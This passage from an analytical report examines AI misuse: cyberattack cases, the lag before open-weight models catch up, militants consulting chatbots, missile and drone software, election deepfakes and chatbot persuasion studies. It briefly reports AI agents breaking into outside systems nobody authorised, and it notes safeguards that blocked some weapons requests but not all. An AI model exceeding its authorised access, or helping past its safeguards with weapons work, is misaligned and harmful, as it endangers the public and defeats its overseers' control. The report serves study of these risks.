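Anthropic concludes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its cases support a narrower claim, that one person or a small team can now do what used to take many people. The undergraduates were studying computer engineering, and one had interned at a security company. The activist knew enough to build a custom scanning tool. AI added to skills these people already had, which a complete novice lacks. Anthropic also calls its results uplift, but it judges this by speed, scale and depth, without comparing these attackers to similar ones who had no AI.

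Anthropic also describes the cases as unusual. In a separate Anthropic study of 832 accounts, 67.3% had used AI to write malicious software, but only 6.5%, about 54 accounts, had used it to move through a network they had already broken into, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The firm adds that careful attackers may avoid Anthropic's models because the company can observe them. Anthropic's figures could therefore miss some of the most capable groups. The attackers described so far were all people who meant to do harm. In 2026, AI agents also broke into outside systems that nobody had authorised them to attack, but this is evidence about control more than about proliferation.

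### How long until anyone can download it

Anthropic could ban each of these attackers, at least for a while, because its models run on servers it controls. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this. The most important number for proliferation is therefore the lag between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Defenders can prepare during that lag, but afterwards anyone with enough computing power can use the ability without supervision.

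In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated the general lag at about four months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives four to eight months, using external data. These figures average over many kinds of task, so the lag for any particular dangerous ability may be shorter or longer. They also depend on benchmarks, which developers can train their models to do well on.

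AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) measures this lag by comparing two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models on AISI's short cyber problems and simulated networks.

| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag | Cost, open against closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short problems | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | $6.12 against $15.17 a problem |
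| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months | $46 against $85 a run |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short problems | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | $0.28 against $12.50 a problem |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months | $1.19 a run |

AISI summarises this as a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. The range describes the best open model on each test, which is the relevant measure if attackers pick the best one. A shrinking lag on the simulated networks, where it is longer, is more worrying because a real attack resembles them more than it resembles a short problem, but AISI has only a few such networks and trusts that comparison less. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the lag might be shorter for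 someone who did.

Price differences also matter, because an attacker who can afford a hundred attempts does not need a model that succeeds most of the time, provided the failures go unnoticed. A hundred runs of GLM-5.2 would cost about $4,600 at the estimated price.

It is uncertain when open models will match Mythos Preview. A lag of four to seven months from its announcement in April 2026 would put that between August and November, but AISI warns that its measurement does not predict how quickly open models will reproduce so large a jump. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI whose weights were due at the end of July, did better than GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American test. It still trailed the leading US models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping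 with attacks. The dispute over open release also involves other uses of open models, including private hosting and safety research.

Attackers who can steal access to a closed model don't need to wait for an open one. Anthropic describes criminals who break into companies, steal their AI access keys, and run further attacks at those companies' expense and under their names. The activist's campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. One Russian-speaking criminal tried and failed to reach an unreleased Claude model by attacking about 30 AI companies in four days.

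### Attackers and defenders

Whether these tools make the world less secure depends on whether attackers or defenders benefit more from them. Anthropic's 2026 cases suggest that attackers do. They used familiar methods, such as stolen passwords, deceptive emails and devices that nobody had updated, but AI reduced the labour required. Small organisations that were once not worth the effort therefore become worth attacking. Defenders also lose some of the benefit of detection. Attackers used to have to spend time replacing malicious software once a security company had identified it, but the Russian-speaking group's AI agents replaced it automatically.

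Defenders also have advantages. A software company can search its own code for flaws before anyone else sees the program, and one repair protects every customer who installs it. AI developers can also give defenders early access to a powerful model, so they can use the lag to prepare. When it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Defenders have told AISI that recent models are much better at finding flaws than earlier ones. Anthropic, which sells these models, says it continues to release them because they are valuable to defenders.

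Some sceptics think the alarm over Mythos Preview was exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports their observation that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks, yet no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. That counts against the direst predictions, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary harm, which would show up as more breaches at more organisations rather than as one disaster. AISI's tests also independently found a large jump in capabilities, so that claim does not rest on Anthropic's word.

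The main disagreement is about how fast organisations repair flaws once someone has found them. A large software company may update its systems within days, while a clinic with old equipment and no security staff may take years or never do so. AI will probably favour defenders at the software company and attackers at the clinic. AISI's simulated networks, which nobody defends, are closer to the clinic. AISI is now building networks with active defences, and tests on those should provide more direct evidence about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

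### Militants with chatbots

Explosives and battlefield tactics fall between software and biology. They need materials, but an armed group already has these and quickly learns whether a change has worked. The best evidence is a study of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram, reported in ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy published the study on 10 July 2026. She conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members.

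HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that, according to former members, both of the group's main factions had set up specialist units to consult chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools themselves, so they passed questions to commanders or the unit. Foreign operatives linked to Islamic State came to train commanders, and one session drew 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. Former members said chatbots had helped the group make more powerful explosives and had advised it to attack in smaller units, after one assault by 200 fighters in which 60 died. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* quotes a man who said his faction asked how to jump motorcycles over the army's trenches, practised, and then did it in an attack.

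Juelich does not measure how much AI improved the group's fighting or claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. Her evidence is former members' memories, and an experienced commander may credit a chatbot with something his own bomb-makers would have worked out. The accounts mostly concern 2023 and 2024, so they describe older models and safeguards. Some systems refused requests about explosives, but the safeguards did not reliably stop them. Newer safeguards may work better, but newer models would also give better answers.

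The finding most relevant to catastrophic risk is that some former members were open to mass-casualty weapons, though the group used AI only for conventional ones. The argument that few people would attempt a biological attack is based on how rarely people have tried. A group that already has training, paid AI accounts and a willingness to kill large numbers of people is more troubling than a lone novice, even without biologists.

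Other militants seem less organised. Researchers think an al-Qaeda affiliate in Mali has used AI to help modify its drones, and supporters of Islamic State and of far-right groups share prompts and split the cost of chatbot subscriptions, according to the German broadcaster DW. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that the overall effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with groups adopting commercial tools as everyone else does. Juelich's evidence fits that forecast fairly well. Her interviewees described many practical improvements, including new types of explosive device, but the group's weapons remained conventional.

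### Nuclear weapons, missiles and drones

Nuclear weapons are the hardest to spread because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Making either takes large, expensive plants that are difficult to hide, and international inspectors monitor the declared ones. Knowledge has long been a smaller obstacle than material. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources, and they came up with a credible one. A chatbot is therefore little help to a small group without the material.

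A state that already has the industry could gain more, by saving engineers' time or evading trade controls. A case from Anthropic shows how such evasion might work, though it did not involve nuclear material. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find intermediaries in China and Hong Kong who could supply European goods that Russia could not buy directly, and to write emails that concealed the end user. Each request looked like routine office work, so the company finds such activity hard to detect.

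Much of the capability of missiles and drones is now in their software. The same Anthropic account describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude Code in place of human engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all of them. The group test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours asked Claude why. Anthropic found no evidence that the group had fielded a working weapon. It banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation software that did not depend on Claude.

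In military drones, AI can be part of the weapon as well as a tool for designing it. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Anthropic reports that a small freelance team in Russia set out to build an autonomous swarm of explosive drones. A small language model on board would choose between attacking, observing and returning, and the system could itself select targets, including people, and order the detonation. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded code onto circuit boards, but Anthropic does not report that any drone flew.

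Cutting off a customer's account does not disable a weapon like this. A chatbot may help write the code, but the finished drone carries its own model and needs no connection to any company. That model is small enough to fall outside rules based on computing power, as are some biological design models. Theft is another way to get the technology. The Russian-speaking espionage group also broke into drone manufacturers, stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system, and spent several days working out how it functioned.

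In Anthropic's weapons cases, the users already had the hardware and expertise, and Claude mainly saved them labour. The cases include only what one company found among its own users, so state programmes that run their own models would not appear. One of the Chinese researchers Anthropic banned was writing software to plan attacks on air defences and had already connected it to a model on a private network.

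## Does AI produce more misinformation, and does it reach people?

AI has made false content much cheaper to produce, and American political campaigns now use far more AI-made material than they did in 2024. There is far less evidence that false content reaches more people as a result. Fake accounts linked to foreign governments still attract very little attention. The clearest ways for false content to reach a larger audience are through paid advertising and through chatbots, which people go to with their questions.

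A false claim does harm only once people see it and take it seriously, unlike malicious software, which does damage as soon as it runs. The ease of making a claim is therefore separate from the number of people it reaches, and AI affects the two differently in each of three cases. People can use AI to make false text, images or video, including deepfakes, which show real people doing or saying things they never did. Software can run accounts that post and repeat content, whether or not AI wrote it. A chatbot can also give a wrong answer to an honest question without anyone intending to mislead.

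### Production, distribution and demand

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) make the best-known argument that fears about AI and misinformation are overblown. They examine the worries that AI will increase the quantity of misinformation, improve its quality and tailor it to individuals.

On quantity, they argue that demand rather than supply limits how much misinformation people consume. More supply would matter only if false stories were scarce or if many people wanted them but were unable to find them. They are free and plentiful, yet most go unnoticed, and the average internet user sees very few. A small group of active users, who tend to be strongly partisan or to distrust institutions, consumes most of them. Conspiracy theories are about equally easy to find everywhere but more popular in more corrupt countries. People also have limited attention, which AI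 does not increase.

On quality, Simon and his co-authors point out that forgers have had photo-editing software for decades, and that most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets, where they would never see a better forgery. AI can improve honest journalism too. Suppose that 2 of every 100 news items a person reads are false. If AI made both kinds 10% more widely read, they would see 0.2 more false items and 9.8 more reliable ones. The boost to false items would have to be 49 times larger to cancel the boost to reliable ones. Simon and his co-authors estimate that it would have to be 20 to 100 times larger.

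AI can tailor a message to every reader, but it does not improve the systems that deliver messages, so the cost of reaching people is still the main limit. They also thought that tailoring added little persuasive power. Many more experiments have since tested this.

Distribution is easy to confuse with demand. A campaign with enough money can buy distribution, which puts its message in front of people, but it cannot buy demand, which determines whether they want the message, believe it or pass it on.

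The argument has gaps, some of which its authors acknowledge. Their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies with competitive media. They set aside chatbot errors because they saw no clear way for these to spread, and they called the idea of chatbots befriending people at scale speculative. The calculation about news diets also treats all false items alike, but a false message on the eve of a vote saying that polling stations have closed can do harm no matter how much reliable news the recipient has read that month.

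### The deepfakes of 2024

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, held a similar view and checked it against the 2024 elections. For *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reviewed every case in *WIRED* magazine's worldwide database of AI use in elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. (They first wrote that most cases were not deceptive, then corrected this to half.) Many of the 39 involved ordinary campaigning. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his voice to read out typed messages when he met voters.

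Without AI, the same content in each of the 39 deceptive cases would have cost an estimated few hundred dollars at most, using photo editors, video editors or voice actors. The most famous case was a phone message in a clone of President Biden's voice, which urged people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The man who made the audio said it took him 20 minutes and $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. A human impersonator would have charged more, but delivering the message would have taken the same phone calls.

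The News Literacy Project, which documented false claims about the 2024 US election, found "cheap fakes" seven times as often as AI-made content. These are crude manipulations made with older methods, such as slowing down a recording or cutting a word from it. In India, someone removed the word "not" from a recording of the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the success of such forgeries to demand, since people who already agree with a message do not examine it closely.

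Their review has two weaknesses. The database contains only cases that somebody noticed, so it may be missing the most convincing forgeries. Also, a few hundred dollars per fake is affordable for one but expensive for a thousand, and hiring an editor takes time. AI is the only way to get fifty forged videos within the hour, though someone who wants just one by next week has little need of it.

### Advertisements in the 2026 midterms

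The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were a much larger test. In May, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found 33 AI-made ads, with about $20 million spent on them. By 4 September it had found 164, with just under $80 million spent, according to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). By the last weekend before the vote, the count was close to 300 and spending was over $187 million, CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports. Comparable spending in 2024 was about $50,000.

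The project finds these ads through news reports, disclaimers and trained coders, and it says it certainly misses some. Coders may have looked harder in 2026, but the rise would still be steep even if the 2024 count missed many ads. The dollar totals are estimates of what sponsors spent on running the ads, so they measure paid distribution and exclude production costs. Fred Davis, who makes campaign ads, said that a scene that once cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026). Sponsors had spent almost $3 billion on political advertising by 9 August, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026), so spending on the AI ads found by early September came to less than 3% of that.

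In the September count, 69% of the ads, accounting for 78% of the spending, had no disclaimer about AI. Of the 220 ads the project had found by 11 October, only 27% had one, according to NDTV's *AI-Generated Political Ads Flood US Midterms, Raising Deepfake Concerns* (2026). No federal law required a disclaimer, and state laws differed.

However, an AI-made ad is not necessarily misinformation, and an unlabelled one is not necessarily deceptive. Salon's *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026) describes ads ranging from lifelike deepfakes of politicians to crowds of invented supporters and slight improvements to ordinary footage. One lifelike ad, which carried a disclaimer, showed Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". Another put him in a Trojan horse with other Democrats in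 ancient Greek costume, which no viewer would have mistaken for a recording.

*WIRED*'s 2024 cases were fairly easy to sort as deceptive or harmless, but many of the 2026 ads are not. Their makers invented scenes to attack an opponent and did not much mind if viewers realised the scenes were fake. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of the people who make such content, had already described this pattern. It reports that influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote someone, to limit legal and reputational risks. It also disputes the usual view that quality, cost and distribution hold deepfakes back, and argues that what resonates depends largely on social context.

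### Why analysts saw little effect

NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that supporters of Republican candidates accounted for more than 90% of the spending on AI ads, and that many of those candidates lost. El-Sayed won in Michigan, and the Democrat James Talarico won in Texas after his opponent's campaign published a fabricated video of him defacing a Bible with a crayon.

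Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, thought many of the AI ads were too absurd to persuade, and that voters respond better to true stories told by real people. One Texas voter took an AI ad as a sign that the campaign did not care about what it was saying. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, found none of the ads memorable but considered them useful for reinforcing a campaign's themes. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly claim that such material mainly reaches people who already agree with it. CNA's experts added that general discontent with the Republican Party worked against its ads.

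These opinions fit the view that demand is the main limit, since the sponsors paid for distribution and still got little in return. But the opinions are impressions from people in the trade, and nobody quoted had measured the ads' effects.

The election result doesn't show whether the ads worked either, because nobody can observe the same election without them. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI ads won a candidate half a percentage point and he lost by six. Without them he would have lost by six and a half, and the headline would have been the same. Nearly all the spending was on one side, and that side was losing ground nationally, so any effect of the ads is hidden in a much larger swing. Campaigns that are behind may also be more willing to run provocative ads, which would make the ads look less effective than they are.

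The same caution applies to victories. Ken Paxton beat Senator John Cornyn in the Texas Republican primary after an ad supporting Paxton showed Cornyn dancing with a Democratic congresswoman, but that does not show that the ad worked. Estimating an ad's effect would require a comparison, for example between similar districts where it did and did not run, and only a fairly large effect would stand out from the ordinary differences between districts. Even a good estimate for 2026 might not hold in 2028, when Steinhauser expects AI ads that viewers cannot tell from filmed ones. Vote counts also would not measure harm to trust.

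### Fabricated images after the Minneapolis shootings

Campaigns plan paid advertising in advance, but when news breaks, many people suddenly want pictures and details that do not yet exist. In January 2026, immigration enforcement agents in Minneapolis shot dead two people, Renee Good and Alex Pretti. Within hours, fabricated images and short clips had spread across social media, according to *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool*, an article in Biometric Update, a trade publication on identity technology. One clip falsely showed Good driving into the agent who shot her. An AI-made image showed Pretti on his knees with a pistol pointed at his head, and news organisations and at least one member of Congress circulated it.

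This case counts against part of Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument. They doubted that many people want misinformation they cannot already find. That is plausible in the long run, but in the first hours after a shocking event, people want any information at all and reliable reports are scarce, so whoever supplies pictures fastest has an advantage. AI's speed matters more in this case than its price. However, people also used older techniques, such as putting false captions on real photographs of other people, and the fakes spread so far partly because newsrooms and a politician shared them. The article does not estimate how many people saw or believed them.

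It also predicted that the same methods would keep voters at home, for instance through fabricated videos of violence at polling stations. CNA reports that the midterms passed without major disruption, so this does not seem to have happened on a large scale. Small, local attempts would be harder to detect, particularly in private messaging groups.

### Foreign accounts without an audience

Foreign governments also used AI to try to influence the midterms, but most of what they produced had few readers. Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, found three China-linked groups of accounts on X that got most of their attention from within their own circles. Some of the accounts belonged to Spamouflage, a long-running operation whose accounts posed as American voters and questioned the integrity of the elections. Darren Linvill, who studies Spamouflage at Clemson University, saw "no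 chance it tips the balance in any real political conversation", according to the Associated Press' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026). He thinks the network is better at harassing members of the Chinese diaspora, which can do harm without persuading any voters.

Graphika had found much the same before the 2024 election. That year Michigan Public (2024) reported that the accounts had gone largely unnoticed by real people, apart from one TikTok account that had some success with a video mocking Biden. Other operations in 2026 produced a great deal:

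- Doppelgänger, a Russian state-backed operation, used more than 50 fake accounts, over 150,000 posts on X and more than 1,000 automated accounts to boost them. Its targets in early October included Israel and France as well as the United States.
- An Iran-linked campaign published about 100 articles under invented names from July 2025, mostly on relations between Iran and the United States.
- Two China-linked operations used ChatGPT to write posts and make images for American debates about tariffs and data centres. OpenAI, which cut them off, found no evidence of substantial genuine engagement, according to VOA's *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to China, Russia and Iran*.

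Two Six Technologies, a contractor that tracks fake Russian and Chinese accounts, found in *More sophistication less slop* that the typical one received one like, share or reply for every 3 to 50 posts. At that rate, the campaigner with several hundred posts about closed polling stations could publish 300 of them and get 6 to 100 reactions. Each year, however, about 15 pro-Russian accounts had tens of thousands of followers and averaged 17 to 22 reactions per post, many from real people. That is still a small audience, but reach depends far more on these few accounts than on the total number of posts.

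Published findings may also miss campaigns that stayed hidden. X announced in October that it had suspended over 13,000 accounts in networks linked to China, Russia and Iran, but gave no evidence and no breakdown by country. On 29 October, Cook (2026) wrote in *PRC Media Influence and U.S. Midterms* that public reporting had not identified visible Chinese activity aimed at the elections, and warned that hardly anyone had examined the messaging app WeChat or Chinese AI models. Graphika published its findings on Spamouflage the next day. A quiet election also does not show that the threat is small, because safeguards may have kept it quiet. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all set up election teams after the US government reduced its own in 2025, and Saifuddin Ahmed of Nanyang Technological University told CNA that it was too early to say whether the safeguards had worked.

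### Swarms

Investigators often recognise networks of fake accounts because the accounts behave alike. In the Dutch election of 2025 they identified 550 accounts on X that mass-retweeted political posts, which requires no AI. Alliance4Europe's *Hungarian elections report CIB Network* (2026) describes how the same accounts returned before Hungary's election in April 2026, using the same methods to push pro-Russian posts and posts favouring the prime minister, Viktor Orbán.

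*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026 by Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, describes swarms as groups of AI agents with lasting identities and memories. The agents work towards a common goal, but each writes differently and adapts to how people respond. A swarm could take part in online communities for months and then create the impression that many independent people share an opinion. People often judge what is normal or true by what those around them seem to think, so a false consensus could influence them even if no single post were persuasive.

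Swarms are the most serious challenge to the claim that production hardly matters. Gaining a following takes months of interesting posts and replies, and that labour is one reason reaching people is so expensive. If AI agents could do this work well, cheaper production would also make distribution cheaper. The agents would still compete for limited attention, though, and Schroeder and colleagues describe what the technology makes possible but do not document a completed campaign. None of the midterm operations described above is a swarm in their sense.

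*The New York Times* identified at least 304 TikTok accounts since January 2026 in which AI-generated influencers promoted Donald Trump's politics, according to Media Confidential's *Fake Avatars Flooding Social Media* (2026), a blog summary of the reporting. Many of the accounts soon disappeared. Trump reposted at least one, a blonde avatar making false claims about the governor of California. A single repost by a president can reach more people than thousands of automated accounts, and reposting doesn't involve AI.

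### Chatbots that get the news wrong

People ask chatbots questions, so the answers already have an audience. The limits that Simon, Altay and Mercier described therefore apply poorly to chatbots. Someone who asks a chatbot when to register to vote is not looking for misinformation, but will still receive it if the answer is wrong.

In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, published the largest test of this kind, led by the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. This widely quoted figure includes the 31% of answers with bad sourcing, such as missing or misleading attributions. The 20% with major errors of accuracy is the better measure of misinformation. ChatGPT,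 for instance, still named Francis as pope after his death.

The test used mid-2025 versions, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. News is also harder for chatbots than most subjects because the facts change after a model's training ends. Even so, one in five answers was seriously inaccurate, a much higher rate than Simon and his co-authors found in the ordinary news diet, where false items are rare.

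The harm depends on how many people rely on the answers. The Standard (2026) reports a survey by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants in which only 1% of respondents called AI their most credible source of election information. But one in five voters planned to use it to look into a race on their ballot, and about two in five had already received election details through an AI search summary. The broadcasters tested chatbots, not search summaries, so the error rate they found does not apply directly to the summaries.

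Campaigners are also paying attention to what chatbots say. Run for Something, a left-wing group, has launched a tool that tracks what language models say about candidates and recommends ways to change it, and a conservative organisation has published research on the sources that models cite most. Schroeder and colleagues warn that AI swarms could fill the web with material for future models to learn from. A false claim planted this way could reach people who never saw the original, because chatbots would repeat it to whoever asked.

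## Can AI change what people believe and how they vote?

A short conversation with an AI model can change what people say they believe, and in text AI models are more persuasive than skilled human persuaders. Most of the change fades within months, and none of the main experiments observed how people voted. Convincing fakes also do harm without persuading anyone, by giving people a reason to doubt genuine recordings and politicians an excuse to dismiss them.

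### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Each person then chats with a model, which is randomly assigned either to argue for the statement or, for the comparison group, to discuss something unrelated. Afterward, everyone rates the statement again.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference between them at the end comes from the argument, not from that day's news or the novelty of talking to a chatbot. In a hypothetical study where average agreement ends at 58 in the first group and 50 in the comparison group, the effect is eight percentage points. A later survey of the same people shows how much of the effect lasts.

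An effect of eight points can come from everyone moving slightly or a few people moving a long way, so it does not mean that 8% of people changed sides. A voter whose support for a candidate rises from 10 to 18 will almost certainly still vote for someone else.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, is the largest study of this kind. It covers three experiments in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average effect across the conditions tested was 9.4 points.

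Conversation itself accounted for some of this. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52%. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one in two American studies. The British study was far larger and allowed up to ten exchanges per conversation, so it is the better guide to long conversations, though not necessarily to brief ones.

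Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average, even when the model had details such as age, party and the person's own reasons for their view. That supports Simon, Altay and Mercier's doubts about tailoring. Providing information helped most. Models told to focus on facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

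Larger models were also more persuasive, but training mattered more than size. The researchers built a second model to predict which of several possible replies would shift opinion most, and used it to choose what the chatbot said. This increased the opinion shift produced by a small open-weight model from about six points to about nine, matching a much larger version of GPT-4o. A propagandist would therefore not need a frontier model or a company's permission, though building the second model took data from more than 56,000 earlier conversations.

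### Voters in three elections

Opinions about a candidate should be harder to shift than opinions about a policy few people have considered. Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues tested this before three elections and published the results in *Nature* in December 2025. Each participant talked with a chatbot that argued for one of two leading candidates. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, an account from Cornell University, gives these effects on people who initially favoured the other side:

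| Election | Participants | Shift towards the chatbot's candidate |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | More than 2,300 | 3.9 points towards Harris, 1.5 towards Trump |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | About 10 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | About 10 points |

One of the researchers told Science in Poland that the shift towards Trump was 2.3 points. The shift towards Harris was about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020, which had moved people by only about one point. The effect may have been smaller in America because voters already felt so firmly about Donald Trump.

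The chatbots persuaded people mainly by being polite and offering evidence, and they became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. Participants knew they were talking to an AI that would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes, so the effect did not depend on hiding that the speaker was an AI. About a third of the American effect remained after a month, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*.

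### AI against expert persuaders

Neither study shows whether campaigns gain anything by using AI instead of people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations with either an AI model or a human persuader, without being told which. The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000. In the three experiments on political opinion, the AI was more persuasive than every group of human persuaders.

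| Human persuaders | Who they were | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | The best 87 from a tournament of 1,154 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 semi-finalists or better at major international contests, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 from a UK fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |

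The debaters chose the issues and had three weeks' notice. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Their effect rose by one point, which was not statistically significant, and was still about four points smaller than the AI's.

In a fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6% of the bonus, while the AI increased them by 21.3%.

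The AI's advantage came largely from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of roughly human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

This makes the result less surprising, and perhaps narrower, than the headline suggests. The platform blocked copying and pasting, so human persuaders could not use prepared paragraphs, as real campaign workers can. People also speak much faster than they type, but the study did not test spoken conversation. Nor did it test persuaders whom the listener already knew and trusted. But campaigns already send billions of text messages in each American election cycle, and a campaign that uses AI for them has no reason to slow it down to human speed.

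### More claims, less accuracy

In the 2025 experiments, an AI model with web search rated 81% of the chatbots' claims as accurate. The researchers checked its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. The changes that made chatbots more persuasive usually made them less accurate too. When the most persuasive version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Selecting the most persuasive reply also lowered accuracy, but only by about two percentage points.

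AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that when a model has to produce more and more claims, it may run out of reliable ones and begin to use weaker or false material. The falsehoods would then be a by-product of the number of claims, not the source of the persuasion. In a test that supports this explanation, the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, and it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

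A chatbot with every persuasive feature combined would make an estimated 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% for the average condition. The listener would therefore hear more than three times as many accurate claims (about 15.5 instead of 4.7) and seven times as many inaccurate ones (about 6.6 instead of 0.9). Whether that leaves someone better informed depends on which claims they remember.

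People seem unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. In the contest with human experts, a persuader's share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether listeners thought their partner had "lied or made things up", and people felt they had learned just as much from inaccurate claims. Accuracy therefore depends mostly on whoever builds and instructs the model. It varied widely in the contest, with some models more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less.

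In all three countries in the *Nature* study, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. Rand adds that accurate claims can also mislead by leaving things out, which fact-checking each claim separately would miss.

### Outside the experiment

These researchers paid people to take part. Participants in the 2025 study could have left after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average, so many of them found the conversation interesting enough to continue. But they had already signed up for a survey, whereas a campaign has to find voters willing to argue with its chatbot, and the voters it most wants to convert are probably the least willing. If one voter in 50 had such a conversation and moved by ten points, the average across all voters would move by only 0.2 points.

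The audience could grow, though. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics, and some campaigns reportedly use AI to exchange texts with voters. The 2026 midterms offer little evidence about such conversations, because the AI material analysts counted was mostly one-way advertisements.

The effect also fades. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations in the contest with human experts, 2,782 participants rated their opinions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a level indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. A campaign could get around this by holding its conversations in the last week before a vote. No one yet knows whether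 repeated conversations would strengthen the effect or only restore what had faded.

Changing an opinion is also different from getting someone to act on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. The AI mostly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the cause, but the increase in signing came mostly from people who already did.

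If voting works similarly, AI may be more useful for getting supporters to the polls than for converting opponents. However, voting takes more effort than signing a petition at the end of a survey.

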